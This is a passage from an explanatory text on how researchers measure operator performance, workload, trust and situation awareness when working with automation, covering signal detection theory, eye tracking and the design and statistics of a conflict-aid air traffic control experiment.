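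Cooke attributes the difference to people expecting more of autonomous agents than of ordinary automation. The design also allows a simpler explanation, which is that a teammate could supply the information missing from the display, but perhaps nobody else on the team could do the agent's job. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to give both failures the same remedy, for instance by letting a participant take over the agent's controls.

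## Measuring what operators do, notice and feel

An operator whose automation is working may do nothing visible for half an hour. An air traffic controller who follows every aircraft during that time would leave the same record of button presses as one who isn't paying attention. Automation also makes some older measures of operator performance invalid. In a tracking task where the computer holds the circle inside the square, tracking error measures the computer's performance instead of the person's. Experimenters therefore make the automation fail and watch what happens, give the operator a second task, record eye movements or brain activity, or ask the operator questions.

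### Detection, delay and control error

The *detection rate* is the share of failures that participants notice within a time limit, so it can depend on the limit chosen. If a conflict aid misses two aircraft that will meet in four minutes, a controller who spots them after three has detected the failure under a four-minute limit but not under a two-minute one. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as noticing. Having participants press a button marked "failure" gives a clear record, but it also leads them to expect failures. Waiting for them to move an aircraft is more natural, but then a controller who has seen the problem and decided to let it develop looks the same as one who has missed it.

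The start of *response time* is similarly hard to define. The clock for a stuck valve could begin when the valve sticks or when a reading on the panel first looks wrong, perhaps minutes later. People who never respond have no response time, and leaving them out can reverse a comparison. Suppose all ten users of one aid notice its failure, after 12 seconds on average, while only five of ten users of another aid notice, after 8 seconds on average. The second aid has the better average even though half its users missed the failure. Experimenters can avoid this problem by plotting the proportion of people who have responded by each moment, which keeps the non-responders in the count.

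Adding different errors together can also hide a change in the kind of error operators make. In their review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (2022), Hinss, Brock and Roy describe professional train drivers who worked simulated eight-hour shifts. Moderately tired drivers took unnecessary actions, such as braking too often. Extremely tired drivers stopped making those errors and instead failed to take necessary actions. The total number of errors could have stayed level despite this change.

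For continuous tasks such as steering, experimenters measure *control error*, usually as the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(Σe² / n)

Here e is the distance from the target at each of n moments. Squaring gives large errors more weight and stops errors to the left and right from cancelling out. But a driver who stays 30 centimetres left of the lane's centre has the same RMSE as one who jumps between 30 centimetres left and 30 centimetres right, though only the second is having trouble keeping the car steady. The standard deviation of the car's position distinguishes the two because it is zero for the first driver. Even then, a large error may reflect a relaxed standard more than a loss of skill, as with the tired pilots in the Cambridge Cockpit.

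### Signal detection theory

A low detection rate can mean that operators could not tell a failure from normal running, or that they could tell but wanted more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false alarms.

| | Operator reports a failure | Operator reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The automation has failed | Hit | Miss |
| The automation is working | False alarm | Correct rejection |

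The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of failures. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions when the automation was working.

The theory assumes that each occasion gives the operator some evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies because displays are noisy and attention wanders. Over many occasions, the evidence forms one bell curve when the automation is working and another, further to the right, when it has failed. In the standard version, both curves are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their centres is the *sensitivity*, d'. The operator reports a failure whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, the *criterion*, c, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the operator leans towards reporting nothing.

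The working curve is therefore centred at −d'/2 and the failure curve at +d'/2. If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first, and then adding them, gives the two formulas that experimenters use:

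d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

In an invented example, controllers look for conflicts by hand and then with an aid that sometimes misses them. They catch far fewer with the aid.

| | By hand | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 70% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 5% | 1% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | −0.253 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.326 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2.17 | 2.07 |
| Criterion, c | 0.56 | 1.29 |

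Sensitivity has barely changed, but the criterion has more than doubled. If the theory's assumptions hold, the controllers can still tell a conflict from safe traffic about as well as before, but they have become more cautious about reporting one. A clearer display would therefore help them little, while changing their expectations or the consequences they face for a false alarm might help more.

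The controllers' caution may even be right. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the criterion that minimises total harm is the natural logarithm of the odds against a failure, divided by d'. When the aid fails one time in twenty, those odds are 19 to 1, and the best c for a controller with a d' of 2.1 is about 1.4, slightly higher than these controllers set it. But if a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion is zero and they are much too cautious.

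A rise in c can also occur because people look away, and the formulas cannot separate this from caution. Suppose the controllers keep their old criterion but look away half the time and report nothing while they do. They lose half their hits and half their false alarms, so H falls to 35 per cent and F to 2.5 per cent. The formulas now give a d' of about 1.6 and a c of about 1.2. Half of the apparent change is a rise in caution that did not happen. To tell whether people were being cautious or looking away, the experimenter needs to know where they were looking.

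The formulas also need many observations. One extra false alarm in a hundred would raise F in the aided condition from 1 to 2 per cent and lower d' from 2.07 to 1.80. A hit rate of 0 or 100 per cent gives an infinite z, and an operator who meets only one failure must score one or the other. Researchers commonly add half an event to each count to keep z finite, but the resulting estimate is still imprecise.

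In continuous monitoring, the number of chances for a false alarm depends on how the experimenter divides up the time. An operator who raises three false alarms in an hour has a false-alarm rate (F) of 5 per cent if the hour is divided into minutes, but 0.8 per cent if it is divided into ten-second intervals. With a hit rate of 70 per cent, d' is 2.2 in the first case and 2.9 in the second, for the same behaviour. Two conditions are comparable only if the experimenter uses the same interval length for both.

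### Ratings of workload and trust

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, participants rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also choose which scale in each of the fifteen possible pairs contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it. Many experimenters skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which can produce a different score, so readers need to know which version a study used. For example, someone who rates a monitoring job 90 for mental demand and 30 for everything else has an average of 40, but a weighted score of 50 if they choose mental demand in all five of its pairs.

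The TLX takes a minute or two and needs no equipment. But people fill it in afterwards, so a single score covers both the quiet stretch and the two minutes of panic when the automation failed. They also tend to judge a task against whatever they did before it, and two people may rate the same workload differently, one at 60 and the other at 40. In *Behavioral Indicators* (2023), Braarud and Pignoni of the Halden project, a nuclear research programme based in Norway, argue that it is hard to determine the nature of excessive workload with any of the techniques for sampling workload. A crew's rating may rise by 20 points without showing whether the crew is comfortably busy or close to losing control, and Braarud and Pignoni look for signs of the difference in the crew's behaviour.

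One behavioural alternative is a *secondary task*, in which the participant presses a button whenever a light or tone comes on while also doing the main job. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main job leaves little spare capacity. The result depends on the choice of signal, because a controller whose eyes are busy may miss a light but still hear a tone. Some people also start to treat the button as the real test and neglect the main job. After a long period of automation, a person could miss a tone because they have too little to do and have drifted off, just as easily as because they have too much to do.

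Experimenters also usually measure trust with ratings. A widely used checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury asks people how far they agree with twelve statements about a system, such as that it is reliable or that they are suspicious of it. Designers want trust to match the machine's actual trustworthiness. Hinss and colleagues, following Lee and See, call this *calibrated trust*. A single rating can't show whether trust is calibrated, because nobody knows what score out of seven is correct for an aid that works 80 per cent of the time. An experimenter can vary the aid's reliability and see whether trust changes with it, or compare the ratings with how often people check the aid. Trust is also different from reliance. A controller with fifteen aircraft on the screen may doubt the aid and still rely on it because there is no time to do anything else.

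### Eye movements and signals from the body

Kovesdi, Rice and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory describe the main gaze measures in *Measuring Human Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (2015). A *fixation* is a pause of the eye on one spot. A *saccade* is the rapid jump to the next spot, during which the person takes in no visual information. *Dwell* is how long a run of fixations stays inside an area the experimenter has marked, such as one gauge, and *time to first fixation* is how long someone takes to look at that area after an event. This last measure helps answer the question that signal detection theory left open, because it distinguishes operators who never looked at the failed gauge from those who looked and did nothing.

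Operators can look at a gauge without understanding it, and changes in some eye measures can have more than one cause. Shorter saccades can indicate a high workload, but their length also depends on which objects on the display stand out. Peak saccade velocity falls with both high workload and fatigue, so experimenters can't use it to tell the two apart. Pupils widen with mental effort but also respond to light, which is difficult to control in a workplace full of screens.

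Nuclear operators walk about, so they have to wear eye trackers as glasses. Kovesdi and colleagues note that some models restrict side vision and may therefore change the behaviour under study. Because the head moves, researchers often have to match each fixation to a place in the control room by hand, for sessions that can last two hours. The glasses Kovesdi and colleagues used were accurate to half a degree, or a little under two centimetres on a panel two metres away. That is accurate enough to identify which display an operator is looking at, but may not be enough to distinguish two small neighbouring indicators.

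Other instruments record heart rate, sweating, the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) or blood oxygen in the brain (measured with near-infrared light shone through the scalp). They take readings throughout a session without asking the operator anything, but none of them measures workload or stress directly. A controller's heart may beat faster because the traffic has become dangerous, because the controller is talking, or because somebody has just walked in.

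### Asking operators what they know

Researchers most often measure situation awareness by stopping the simulation and questioning the participant. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, the screens go blank without warning and the participant answers questions about what was on them. An air traffic controller might be asked how high an aircraft was flying (perceiving the situation), whether it was following its clearance (understanding it) and which aircraft it would meet next (predicting it). The session then resumes, and the experimenter marks the answers against the simulator's records.

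SAGAT tests what operators know against the facts, which a self-rating does not. But in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (2018), De Winter, Eisma and colleagues list six problems with freezing the task to ask questions. People forget while they answer. In one driving study by Gugerty, they lost information over the 14 seconds a full report took. The freeze may disturb what they do next, and it takes them out of the situation they are meant to be aware of. It captures only what they can put into words, although skilled people do a good deal without conscious thought. It samples awareness at a few moments and can miss everything in between. Finally, it removes the displays that people deliberately rely on instead of memorising the information.

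Endsley tested two of these objections and found that the delay and the interruption had only minor effects on scores. McGowan and Banbury, however, found that the interruptions harmed performance on the task itself. The objection about displays seems the most serious for automation research. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment by Walker and others in which teams planned a task by voice alone, with video, or with a data link. SAGAT scores fell as the equipment improved, because people with better displays had less need to remember things. A designer who relied on those scores would have chosen the voice-only system. An automation experiment that gives one group a more informative display could produce the same misleading result.

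How well SAGAT predicts performance is also uncertain. In the largest study de Winter and colleagues review, with 190 people in a simple driving simulator, SAGAT scores had a correlation of 0.44 with avoiding crashes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Several smaller studies of air traffic controllers and control-room operators found no significant relationship. Durso and colleagues gave 89 people a set of ordinary cognitive tests and used the results to predict their air traffic control performance. Adding SAGAT scores improved the prediction too little to be worth including them. Perhaps people with good memories do well at both SAGAT and the task itself.

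The Situation Present Assessment Method leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The participant first accepts a question and then answers it, and the experimenter times the answer. A controller who hasn't memorised an aircraft's height still gets credit for knowing where to find it. But the questions add to the work, and one about a particular pair of aircraft may cause the controller to notice that they are converging.

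Eye tracking can avoid the need to question operators during the task. In the thesis *New Tools and Technology for the Study of Human Performance* (2003), Drøivoldsmo argues that measurement should stay close to the topic of study and to the time line, and considers eye tracking a promising way to do this. Drøivoldsmo, Skraaning and others at Halden had already built such a measure in 1998, the Visual Indicator of Situation Awareness (VISA). Plant experts marked in advance which parts of the displays would carry important information in each scenario, and VISA scored how attentive operators were to those parts. In two separate studies, VISA had correlations of −0.52 and −0.53 with the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), a freeze-probe questionnaire about whether plant readings have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

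The negative correlations are odd because SACRI scores normally rise with awareness. If VISA scores rose with attention to the important areas, the operators who looked at those areas most knew least about the plant. That could happen, since someone who has lost track of a process may stare at it. But the Halden researchers took the correlations as support for VISA, which makes sense only if one of the two scores was reversed, so that a low number meant good awareness. The coefficients alone don't show which explanation is right. Regardless of sign, the two measures shared a little over a quarter of their variance, so neither could replace the other. Scoring gaze by hand was also so laborious that the project turned to a questionnaire about which plant readings had mattered. The questionnaire's validity is still disputed.

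De Winter and colleagues found a much stronger result for gaze. They asked 86 people to watch six dials for about ten minutes and press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and participants wrote down the state of the dials. People who more often glanced at a dial while its pointer was crossing detected more crossings, with a correlation of 0.78 across participants. For single crossings the correlation was only 0.31, as expected, because averaging over many crossings removes much of the chance variation. The answers participants gave when the screen went blank, known as freeze probes, were poor and only weakly related to detection.

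This is good evidence that gaze predicts detection in this kind of task, but weaker evidence that gaze measures awareness. Somebody who doesn't look at a dial while the pointer crosses its threshold can hardly report the crossing, so the gaze and detection scores overlap almost by design. De Winter and colleagues make the same criticism of a study in which SAGAT scores predicted scores on a hazard anticipation test. In the dial task, participants also had little to understand or predict, because the dials had no meaning beyond their thresholds.

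### Continuous measurement in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to track the operator's state from moment to moment. In *Developing Eye Movement-based Situation Awareness Measurement in Multi-Module Operation* (2026), Kim and Kim tested a gaze measure for small nuclear plants where one person may supervise several reactors. They measured *entropy*, the unpredictability of where the operator will look next. If someone always looks from pressure to water level to temperature and back, the entropy is zero. If the next glance is always equally likely to go to either of two places, it is one bit. They calculated one value for glances within a reactor's displays and another for switches between reactors, and compared both with SACRI scores in 46 recordings from a compact simulator.

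More disorderly gaze was associated with poorer awareness, and the two entropies together explained 28 per cent of the variation in SACRI scores. The participants had studied nuclear systems but were not described as licensed operators. Each performed four scenarios, so the 46 recordings came from far fewer than 46 people, but the analysis treats each recording as a separate observation. The evidence for between-reactor entropy is also weaker than the overall result suggests. This entropy is zero by definition with one reactor, and among the 21 recordings with two reactors its correlation with awareness was a negligible −0.09. Most of its apparent effect therefore comes from the difference between running one reactor and two. Kim and Kim say that their equation applies to three or more reactors, but they tested at most two.

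Their yardstick has a weakness too. They scored SACRI with A′, a relative of d' that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination and doesn't assume bell curves. With H above F, its usual formula is:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

In the invented example, the controllers' A′ falls from 0.90 when they work by hand to 0.84 when they use the aid, although d′ hardly changes. A change in caution can therefore look like a loss of sensitivity when measured by A′, which is also a coarse measure with only nine questions per reactor.

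Festa, Kim and colleagues, among them Endsley, measured brain signals in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025). Participants worked at three difficulty levels of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery and in a separate vigilance condition. The researchers collected near-infrared data from 24 people and EEG from 29, with 18 people in both sets, and gave everyone SAGAT and the TLX. With both measures, they could check whether a signal follows awareness or only workload, which tend to change together when a task gets harder. But a signal chosen because it agrees with SAGAT may also reproduce SAGAT's faults.

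In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), Borghini, Latrach and colleagues had twenty professional air traffic controllers handle dense traffic in three eight-minute phases, first with automated tools, then without them, and finally with the tools back but malfunctioning. In the last phase, for instance, the conflict solver marked aircraft as dealt with but left the conflict unsolved. The researchers calculated workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort every second from sixteen EEG electrodes, then combined the links between these five measures into a single score.

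The score did not differ significantly between the phases, and neither did the controllers' self-ratings, an expert's ratings or an index of performance. The score was higher at the controllers' best moments than at their worst, as the researchers had predicted. However, the index used to identify those moments is the expert's rating divided by the controller's own rating and by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. With the same expert rating and response time, controllers who rate themselves 2 out of 5 get an index twice as high as those who rate themselves 4.

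Borghini and colleagues also had to drop three controllers because their EEG recordings were corrupted. Movement and other interference spoiled about 20 per cent of the remaining data on average, and the researchers replaced it with estimated values. The five states are not independent measurements either. Effort is the strength of one brain rhythm at the front of the head, and workload is that strength divided by the strength of another rhythm, so the two will be related to some extent by definition. With 17 people and one fixed order of phases, the study can't show that malfunctions leave controllers unaffected, but it gives little reason to think that this score would detect a malfunction.

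### When ratings and behaviour disagree

People can keep their performance steady by working harder. In *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* (2024), Ayala, Kearns and colleagues report signs of this in inexperienced pilots. As the simulated flight became more demanding, the pilots changed how they looked around the cockpit, which seems to have kept the effect on their flying small. An experimenter who had recorded only their flying might have concluded that the difficulty had barely increased.

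A task can also feel easier because the person has stopped doing part of it. A controller who no longer checks the aid will probably report a low workload, and the lapse won't show in the performance record until the aid misses a conflict. Measures can also differ between people working on the same task. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen point out in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance* that pilots do not fly alone, so a measure taken from one of them may not describe the crew.

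*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), by Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, is a clear case of performance measures disagreeing with measures of trust and confidence. The researchers kept military personnel awake for more than 24 hours and analysed data from 36 of them, all formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Everyone did one session without automation while alert and, as they grew more tired, three with an aid that highlighted possible targets. The aid missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, and it behaved the same way throughout. Detection accuracy with the aid held steady across the sessions, but trust in the aid fell. So did *metacognitive sensitivity*, how well people's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their mistakes.

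The study can't show that the aid protected tired people's accuracy, because nobody searched without it while tired. Participants grew more tired and saw more of the aid's errors over the same hours, so either could have caused the fall in trust. Measuring both trust and detection was still useful, because detection did not suffer when trust fell. Smith and colleagues might have expected worse detection if they had collected only trust ratings, and would have concluded from detection alone that a night without sleep made no difference to people using the aid.

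Ratings can therefore show how automation felt to its users, but an experiment also needs performance data to show how well they worked with it. Performance data alone can show that they coped, but not how much effort it took or how close they were to their limit. In the sonar task, operators have to give a confidence rating for every object they report, and the navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to investigate. Tired operators who find as many threats as before can still misdirect the response if they are as confident in their wrong reports as in their correct ones.

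## Assigning people to conditions and drawing conclusions

Suppose controllers using a highly automated conflict aid take twelve seconds longer to deal with a missed conflict than controllers using a simpler one. The aid may have slowed them, the slower controllers may have happened to get that aid, or everybody may have used it last, when they were tired. An experimenter rules out most of the alternatives before the first session by deciding who uses which aid and in what order.

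If controllers could choose, those who dislike watching traffic might prefer the aid that does more of it, and the experimenter would be comparing two kinds of people as well as two aids. *Random assignment* prevents this because the experimenter uses a coin or a computer to decide who gets which aid. The groups will still differ a little in skill and in how well they slept, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large such differences tend to be. They measure them in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical distance of people's scores from the average. With 102 people in each group, the two averages typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations by chance. With eight in each, the figure is 0.5, so one group in a small experiment can easily be noticeably better than the other before anyone uses the automation.

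### Separate groups or the same people twice

In a *between-subjects* design, each person works in one condition. In a *within-subjects* design, everyone works in all of them, and the experimenter compares people with themselves. A naturally quick controller is quick with both aids, so most of the variation between people drops out of the comparison. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's scores, n the number of people in each condition, and r the correlation between the same person's scores in the two conditions. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in the difference between the conditions, is then:

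Separate groups: σ√(2/n)

Same people: σ√(2(1 − r)/n)

When people's scores in the two conditions correlate at r = 0.7, testing 20 people in both conditions gives as precise a comparison as splitting about 133 people into two groups. The smaller sample is a large advantage in studies of pilots or reactor crews, who are hard to recruit.

The drawback of testing the same people in every condition is that they start the second with more practice, more fatigue and some experience of the first. Researchers usually deal with this by *counterbalancing*, which means giving different people the conditions in different orders. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, for example, pilot trainees flew three simulated flights of about twenty minutes each in a counterbalanced order, so that no flight benefited more than the others from practice.

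Some conditions can't come second because people can't forget what they have learned. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* therefore combined within-subjects and between-subjects designs. Novices searched for mines with an aid that made 17 errors in every 100 trials. In one setting it made 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and in the other 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Everyone used both settings in a counterbalanced order, but the experimenters told only one group about the aid's bias and used a separate group for comparison. They also included two blocks without the aid to measure how much the novices improved through practice alone.

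Counterbalancing cancels an effect of order only if the effect is equally large in both directions. Someone who starts with an unreliable aid may keep checking everything after switching to a good one, while someone who starts with the good aid may take only a few minutes to discover that the second is worse. This is *carry-over*, and averaging the two orders doesn't remove it. The experimenter can look for it by comparing the orders and, if it is large, can analyse only each person's first session, which leaves a between-subjects comparison with half the data.

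Skipping counterbalancing is riskier, though sometimes defensible. In the driving study *How Can I Trust You?*, everyone completed a low-risk drive and then a high-risk one, and trust and reliance were lower in the second. The experimenters argue that the fixed order can't explain the drop, because trust normally grows as people use automation. This argument rules out growing familiarity as the cause, but boredom or tiredness could have lowered the ratings. For a third drive, the experimenters split people into separate groups, one with an early failure and one with a late failure. They also told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, to discourage them from treating the three drives as one long trip.

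### The first failure

For a job where automation rarely fails, a person's first failure in an experiment is the most realistic one, because only the first is a complete surprise. However, it yields just one observation per person. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, tried to overcome this by pooling 26 studies in which pilots faced events they had not been warned about, such as an aircraft on the runway, a warning light or an invalid instruction from air traffic control. Pilots missed 48 per cent of first events and 29 per cent of later ones. An experimenter who averages over many failures per person therefore mostly learns about operators who already know that something may go wrong.

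The drop came entirely from events outside the window, where the miss rate fell from 50 to 23 per cent. For events inside the cockpit it stayed at 41 per cent. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots already expect trouble on the instrument panel because they meet it in real flying, so the first such event in a simulator did not surprise them much.

These figures do not come from random assignment, however, because the comparison combines results from different studies. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) call the first events "black swans" and the later ones "gray swans". They warn that many studies of first events outside the window used a "highway-in-the-sky", an instrument-panel display that draws the flight path in perspective and tends to keep pilots' eyes inside the cockpit. Without that display, pilots missed 33 per cent of the first outside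 events, so surprise probably accounts for less than the full 27-point drop.

An experiment on how people respond to a truly unexpected failure needs different participants in each condition, because each person can experience a first failure only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave each participant one failure in a 30-minute session. Among people running several flight tasks at once, more detected the failure in the group that had it in the first ten minutes than in the group that had it in the last ten.

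Researchers need to observe each driver's response to more than one failure to separate differences between drivers from variation within the same driver. With only one failure per driver, they cannot tell whether a slow response came from a slow driver or from an ordinary driver on a bad occasion. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) modelled both kinds of variation in response times in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*.

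Repetition may also matter less when the automation warns the operator to take over. The drivers in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* received four take-over requests on public roads. Their attention to the road did not differ significantly across the four requests, although they tended to look ahead slightly more before the first. A driver who expects a warning has less reason to watch for trouble than one whose car may fail without warning.

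### An air traffic experiment from start to finish

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) scripted six failures for each person, so the failures could not all be complete surprises. They recruited 204 students at the University of Western Australia. Everyone first spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft in a separate task. Then, during a break, the experimenters randomly assigned 102 people to each of two conflict aids.

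All participants then had 25 minutes of training and a 30-minute practice session without automation, so they could do the job by hand before an aid did part of it. After five minutes of instruction on their own aid, they worked through three 30-minute scenarios. They accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them off as they left, and kept every pair at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The sector usually held about eight aircraft.

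The scenarios contained 30 conflicts. The two automated aids each handled 24 and missed the same six. The lower-degree aid highlighted pairs of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths, and the participant had to work out whether they would come too close. The higher-degree aid resolved the conflict itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

Every three minutes the program paused, with the aircraft still visible, and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement in the task from 1 to 10. Each failure came about three minutes after one of these pauses. Only a fifth of the pauses came before a failure, so a pause was a poor warning.

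Griffiths and colleagues compared the groups with t-tests. t is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the aids made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. In the rows with "about", d is calculated from t and the group sizes.

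| Measure | Higher-degree group compared with lower | t | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of missed conflicts resolved | No significant difference | 1.49 | 0.14 | about 0.21 |
| Time taken to resolve them | 12.1 seconds slower | 3.27 | below 0.01 | 0.46 |
| False alarms | Fewer | 4.47 | below 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Trust | Higher | 6.73 | below 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Workload | Lower, but not significantly | 1.79 | 0.08 | about 0.25 |
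| Task engagement | Lower, but not significantly | 2.00 | 0.05 | about 0.28 |
| Fatigue | No significant difference | below 1 | | below 0.14 |

Dividing 12.1 seconds by t gives a standard error of 3.7 seconds, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the delay runs from about 5 to 19 seconds. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed the simulation used, covers 1.7 nautical miles in 12 seconds, or a third of the required separation.

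Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute this delay to the aids, but not necessarily to their degree of automation. The scenarios also contained 18 near misses, pairs that flew at the same height and came close without breaking the limit, and the lower-degree aid highlighted these too. If the aid worked as described, any converging pair at the same height that it did not highlight was a missed conflict, so a participant who noticed this pattern could act without judging the distance. The higher-degree aid left both missed conflicts and near misses alone, so they looked the same. Some of the 12 seconds may come from this difference in what the screen showed. An experimenter could check by having the lower-degree aid fail to highlight some near misses as well.

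### Separating a person's average from the changes around it

Griffiths and colleagues also wanted to know whether a person's state could predict how well they coped with the next failure. Because people use rating scales differently, the researchers split each rating into two parts. The *between-person* part is the person's average over all 30 pauses minus the sample's average. The *within-person* part is the average of the last two ratings before a failure minus that person's average over all pauses.

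In an invented example, a participant's workload ratings average 6, and the sample's average is 5. Just before a failure, the participant gives ratings of 7 and 8, which average 7.5. The between-person part is 6 − 5 = 1, and the within-person part is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5.

The six results from each person aren't independent, since someone who catches one missed conflict is more likely than average to catch the next. A *multilevel model* allows for this by giving each person their own baseline. For the chance of resolving a missed conflict, the model can take this form:

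ln[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = b₀ + b₁Dⱼ + b₂Bⱼ + b₃Wᵢⱼ + b₄BⱼWᵢⱼ + uⱼ

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that person j resolves missed conflict i, where i runs from 1 to 6. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of doing so.
- Dⱼ is the aid, coded as 0 for the lower degree and 1 for the higher.
- Bⱼ is the between-person part of the rating, and Wᵢⱼ is the within-person part before conflict i.
- b₀ is the baseline for a typical person with the lower-degree aid and average ratings.
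- b₁ is the effect of the aid, b₂ the effect of a person's average state, and b₃ the effect of a change around that average in somebody whose average is typical of the sample.
- b₄ is the interaction, which shows whether a change matters more for people with a high average than for people with a low one.
- uⱼ is how far person j's baseline lies above or below the typical one for reasons the model leaves out. The model assumes that these values follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

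For response time, the left-hand side becomes the time in seconds, and the right-hand side gains a term eᵢⱼ for the remaining variation from one failure to the next. Griffiths and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of the four ratings.

Most of the variation in performance was within people, 63 per cent of it for accuracy and 85 per cent for response time. Repeating the failures therefore makes the estimate of average performance more precise. For response time, the average of one person's six responses has a variance of 0.15 + 0.85/6, or about 29 per cent of that of a single response. Six failures each from 102 people thus give about as much information about the group's average speed as one failure each from 350 people.

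With both aids taken together, the following ratings were significantly related to accuracy:

| State | Person's average one point above the sample's | Rating one point above the person's own average |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | No significant relation | Odds of resolving the conflict 1.75 times lower |
| Fatigue | Odds 1.13 times lower | Odds 1.40 times lower |
| Trust | No significant relation | Odds 1.36 times higher |
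| Task engagement | No significant relation | No significant relation |

None of the four predicted response time in this analysis. Griffiths and colleagues write "times less likely", but their model estimates odds, not probabilities. Somebody who normally resolves 80 per cent of missed conflicts has odds of 4 to 1. Dividing those odds by 1.75 gives about 2.3 to 1, or 70 per cent. Dividing the 80 per cent itself by 1.75 would wrongly give 46 per cent.

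The experiment randomly assigned the aid but not the ratings, so the relationships between ratings and performance are correlations. Everyone met the same six missed conflicts, and if a hard one followed a busy spell, people would report a high workload and then miss it, even if workload had no effect. The model has a baseline for each person but none for each conflict, so it can't rule this out. There were also 24 tests (four ratings by two performance measures, with three terms for each combination), and about one would be significant by chance if no rating mattered. Four were significant, which is more than chance would normally produce, though any one of them could still be a false positive.

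Griffiths and colleagues tested whether the ratings mattered more with one aid than the other. This would be a *cross-level interaction*, in which a lower-level relationship (here, between a person's passing state and the next result) changes with a higher-level variable (here, the aid), as Aguinis, Gottfredson and Culpepper (2013) explain in *Best-Practice Recommendations for Estimating Cross-Level Interaction Effects Using Multilevel Modeling*. Adding the necessary terms to the model did not improve its fit to the data.

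The results look different when each group is analysed separately. With the lower-degree aid, a one-point rise in a person's workload cut the odds of resolving a conflict by a factor of 2.02 and slowed the response by 5.76 seconds. Rises in fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.71, while rises in trust multiplied them by 1.54. With the higher-degree aid, rises in workload cut the odds by a factor of 1.51, but fatigue and trust had no significant relation to performance. The direct comparison gave no evidence of a difference between the groups, so these results don't show that fatigue matters only with the lower-degree aid. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two estimates hardly differ.

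### What did not replicate

The higher-degree aid was the same one that the group had given to 102 students in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024). Two interactions found in that experiment did not replicate. When trust rose, people whose average trust was middling or high responded more slowly to the next failure, by 9.79 seconds per point among those with high trust. When fatigue rose, only people who were less tired than average responded faster, by 5.24 seconds per point. The later experiment did show a relation between workload and accuracy, which the earlier one had not.

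Griffiths and colleagues point out that the new participants reported more fatigue and a higher workload. If extra fatigue helps only people who are fresh, a more tired sample would include fewer people who could show the effect. The extra hour of judging aircraft beforehand was another change, but they doubt it mattered, because accuracy and speed were similar in both experiments. They now regard the earlier trust result as counterintuitive. It doesn't seem so odd to me, since people who trust an aid more may well check it less. More simply, both interactions may have been chance findings. The effect of the aid itself, which was tested by random assignment and a direct comparison of two large groups, agreed with earlier research.

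### Statistical power

*Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Experimenters usually aim for 80 per cent. For two separate groups of n people, the smallest effect they can detect with that power is approximately:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The 1.96 is the cut-off for significance at the 5 per cent level, and 80 per cent of a standard normal distribution lies below 0.84. With 102 people in each group, d is 0.39 standard deviations. The delay that Griffiths and colleagues found was slightly larger, at 0.46.

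Using only one failure per person would have made the comparison of accuracy much weaker. With two groups of 102 people and one yes-or-no result per person, an experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, such as 60 per cent against 40. With groups of 20, the difference would have to be more than 40 points.

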